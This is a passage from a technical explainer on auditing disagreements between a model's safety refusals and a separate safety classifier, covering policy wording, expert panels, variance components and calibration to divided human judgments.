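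A disagreement can also disappear because the shared text words the same rules differently. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 prompts with the same definition of harm and gave them all to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Depending on the prompt, it judged between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful. The harmful rate varied by up to 39.6 percentage points for copyright requests but only 4.3 for chemical and biological requests. The developer should try several wordings of the shared policy and attribute the disagreement to the old policies only if it disappears under most of them.

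A shared policy also leaves plenty of room for interpretation. The three graders in Zhang and colleagues' study all had OpenAI's full specification. Yet the share of the most divisive scenarios that all five OpenAI models failed was 9.7% when a majority of graders had to fail an answer, and 49.4% when one grader was enough.

Suppose many of the 105 remaining disagreements concern corrections to virus-growing instructions, which the policy in the earlier example didn't cover. The developer adds a sentence saying that correcting instructions counts as giving them, and another 25 disagreements disappear, bringing the total removed by the two policy steps to 80. The clarified clause needs a test on fresh requests, in case it only fits the disputed ones. A control version with an irrelevant sentence of the same length is also useful, since Weng and colleagues found that irrelevant additions can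 flip verdicts.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* tested rewritten rules on 5,000 real conversations not used in the rewriting. One model judged each conversation under 12 ways of reading a rule. The study measured disagreement among the verdicts by entropy, which is 0 when all 12 verdicts agree and 1 when they split evenly. Rewriting a rule about torture and slavery reduced average entropy from 0.265 to 0.027. Seven people checked the rewrites, and most of them saw no substantial change in meaning in the chosen versions.

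However, the original rule required the model to "discourage and oppose" torture, while the new one only forbids promoting or condoning it. A reply about a recipe doesn't oppose torture, so it was unclear whether it complied with the old rule, but it obviously complies with the new one. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the fact that the new rule requires less. A developer should check whether the judges also agree more on the difficult requests the rule was written for.

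### The expert panel

Eighty disagreements remain. Suppose seven specialists judge each request under the clarified policy, without knowing which layer objected, and write down their reasons. The developer mixes in requests the layers agreed on, so the panel doesn't assume every case is contested. The specialists split on 50 of the 80 and agree on the other 30.

As with the ten biologists who judged the vaccine question, the 50 cases that divided the specialists count as legitimate ambiguity only if the specialists understood the rule and the facts the same way. If they cite different readings of a clause, the developer should return to the previous step. On the other 30 requests, one layer is wrong, and the audit hasn't shown why.

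Published labels can hide such disagreements. *DRIP-R* (2026) describes a benchmark built on ambiguous shop policies. Adjudication did not explicitly settle about 75% of the cases where its annotators disagreed, and in those cases the team used the higher of the two scores.

### A different order gives a different split

Some disagreements have more than one possible remedy. If a vague ban on "detailed" instructions makes a classifier flag a general answer, either a higher threshold or a definition would stop the flag, so the audit credits whichever the developer tries first. Suppose this is true of 60 of the 220 disagreements that the threshold and policy steps removed:

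| | Thresholds first | Policy first |
|---|---|---|
| Credited to thresholds | 140 | 80 |
| Credited to policy | 80 | 140 |

The main cause changes even though the requests and judges are the same. It is better to test each change separately on all 300 disagreements and report that 80 respond only to the threshold change, 80 only to the policy change, and 60 to either one.

Consulting the experts before clarifying the policy would also distort the result. They might also have disagreed about the 25 requests that the clarification settled, and the developer would then have counted 75 cases of legitimate ambiguity instead of 50.

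Studies from 2025 and 2026 have carried out parts of such an audit. Weng and colleagues come closest. They measured rerun noise, then changed the policy, and separated clear cases from ambiguous ones, but they did not match thresholds. Their judges were all language models asked for verdicts, so the study doesn't cover refusals.

*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) sorted disagreements by cause, using the 200 simulated caregiver-patient conversations that two models had scored most differently. It attributed 42% to ambiguous categories, 28% to different thresholds for patronising language, 18% to borderline statements and 12% to different readings of how the patient felt at the end. The study identified these causes by inspecting the conversations. It did not change a threshold or a rule to see whether the difference disappeared. It also reports that the threshold difference moved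 final scores by less than 0.05, so it may not be why those conversations were among the 200.

### Variance components

An audit explains individual disagreements, while generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, estimates how much each source of variation contributes overall. Bayerl and Paul (2007), in *Identifying Sources of Disagreement*, recommend using it after kappa, which measures disagreement but doesn't explain it. When they reanalysed a study of phonetic transcription, differences between the annotation teams explained only 0.41% of the variance and the level of detail required explained 34%, so retraining the annotators would have achieved little.

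For safety judges, every judge assesses every request under every wording of the policy, several times. The total variance is then a sum:

σ² = σ²(request) + σ²(judge) + σ²(wording) + σ²(request × judge) + σ²(request × wording) + σ²(judge × wording) + σ²(all three) + σ²(rerun)

The request component is the signal, because it reflects real differences in how objectionable the requests are. The judge component is large when one judge objects more often overall than the others, and the wording component is large when one version of the policy makes all judges stricter.

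For example, over many reruns, judge A might object to a question about ricin 60% of the time and to one about a blood test 20% of the time. Judge B objects 80% and 40% of the time, so it is 20 points stricter than A on both, which adds to the judge component. Judge C objects 20% and 60% of the time. It has the same average as A but ranks the requests in the opposite order. This is an interaction between request and judge, and no single threshold would make A and C agree on both requests.

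Judge and wording interact when a version of the policy makes one judge stricter but leaves another unchanged or makes it more lenient. Which layer is stricter may then depend on the text the developer happened to use. Zhang's main experiment had only one judge, so it can't separate this interaction from a general effect of wording. Zhang calls for a fully crossed design to separate them.

Messing used such a design on 141 responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, with three judges. The judge component made up 43.8% of the variance, request × judge 16.7% and judge × wording 12.4%. Wording by itself contributed less than 0.5%, so changes in wording seem to have moved the judges in different directions, and the effects largely cancelled out. Messing suggests recalibrating or removing a judge when the judge component is large, and reviewing particular cases when request × judge is large.

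However, these shares describe uncertainty in the benchmark's average score. Messing's formula divides the judge component by the number of judges, and the request × judge component by both the number of judges and the number of responses. Without these divisions, the request × judge component is roughly 50 times as large as the judge component for a single verdict. A developer who wants to explain individual disagreements should therefore use the undivided components.

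Yes-or-no verdicts also make it hard to separate differences in threshold from differences in ranking. In the invented table, the model objects to only 0.1 percentage points more requests than the classifier does. That difference accounts for about one part in 4,000 of the squared differences between their verdicts, so the analysis would count nearly all 400 disagreements as interaction or noise. A stricter threshold changes verdicts only on borderline requests, so this count would include the 140 disagreements that disappeared when the thresholds matched. Separating the two causes requires scores such as logits, on which a stricter judge is higher by a similar amount on all requests.

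Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, uses simulated ratings to show why reruns alone are misleading. Three models rated 120 short texts with four wordings of the instructions, five times each. For a single model and wording, alpha across reruns was between 0.91 and 0.94. But the generalizability coefficient, which asks how well one rating would hold up with another acceptable model and wording, was only 0.74:

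coefficient = σ²(request) / (σ²(request) + variance that reorders requests)

Here the rated texts correspond to requests. Running the same configuration five times raised the reliability coefficient to 0.78, while four ratings from two models and two wordings raised it to 0.88. Kishore had also made the simulated models favour longer texts, and neither the reliability coefficients nor the usual measures of agreement with people revealed this bias.

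Kishore's estimate for the judge component was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The interval is wide because three models are too few to show how much models in general differ. A developer who cares only about one model and one classifier should treat them as fixed and compare the two objection rates directly. Wordings are easy to add, and Kishore recommends six to ten.

### Calibration when there is no single right answer

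Retuning a layer assumes there is a correct score to aim for. If informed reviewers split 60 to 40 on the vaccine researcher's question, it is unclear what a classifier's probability should match. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) show that the usual measure of calibration can fail in such cases. They took sentence pairs that 100 people had each labelled and imagined a classifier that predicts the share of votes for each label exactly. It always agrees with the majority, but its average confidence is only about 75%, so its expected calibration error is 0.25. An ordinary language model's error was 0.14, so it looked better calibrated than a perfect predictor of human opinion. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025) repeats the objection that such measures assume a single valid label.

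Baan and colleagues propose calibrating to the spread of human verdicts instead. For a yes-or-no verdict, the error on one request is the gap between the classifier's score and the share of people who would flag it, as in the earlier comparison of two biology classifiers. The choice of target matters in practice. Temperature scaling cut the language model's usual calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but reduced its average distance from the human votes only from 0.26 to 0.22.

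Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, compared calibration on majority labels with calibration on the spread of votes in nine tests with small models. Calibrating on the spread predicted human votes better in all nine, with a much larger advantage for text than for images. Part of the advantage for text may come from the study's design, because Dogah fitted the vote-spread method on the same kind of contested items used in the test, but fitted the majority-label method only on ordinary items.

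The reply to the objection is convincing for safety judges as long as the votes come from people who know the subject and apply the clarified policy. Otherwise, the classifier learns to reproduce the voters' carelessness and misreadings. Estimating the share of experts who would flag a single request also takes many votes. If four of seven experts would flag it, the share among all such experts could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 90%. With a small panel, it is safer to compare average scores with average votes over groups of similar requests. Somebody still has to decide what share of expert objections justifies a flag, since calibration doesn't determine that threshold.

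The audit's threshold step avoids this problem because matching two judges' objection rates requires no labels. The missing target matters afterwards, when the developer must choose which of the two thresholds to keep.

### Matching responses to causes

The 80 disagreements attributed to the policy need different responses. Suppose 35 involve a rule that the developer deliberately gave only to the classifier, such as a ban on searching compiled programs for vulnerabilities. Another 20 come from accidental differences between the two texts, and 25 come from the unclear clause. Deliberate differences can't be identified from the verdicts, so the developer's records have to show which ones they are.

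| Cause | Disagreements | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun noise | 40 | Combine several runs where a wrong verdict is costly |
| Coding errors | 60 | Fix the refusal detector or the coding rules |
| Different thresholds | 140 | Retune one layer, then check for new disagreements |
| Deliberate policy difference | 35 | Leave it in place |
| Accidental policy difference | 20 | Align the policies and retrain |
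| Unclear clause | 25 | Rewrite the rule and retrain |
| Experts divided | 50 | Send to review |
| One layer wrong, reason unknown | 30 | Retrain that layer |

Rewriting a rule has no effect on a classifier that learned the old one until the developer retrains it. Retuning the threshold is much faster, but it is the wrong response to a policy problem. A higher threshold might stop the classifier from flagging harmless corrections to a laboratory protocol, but it would also let through some requests that the policy clearly forbids.

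Reviewing the 50 contested requests is practical because they make up only one in 2,000. If a reviewer can't respond in time, the policy's owner should choose and record a default verdict. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for training classifiers on the full spread of expert labels, which would help a classifier recognise contested requests and pass them to a reviewer.

For the 30 requests where one layer was wrong, the new training labels should come from the expert panel, because using the other layer's labels would also copy its mistakes. Thirty examples are too few for both training and testing, so the developer should collect similar requests and hold some out for testing.
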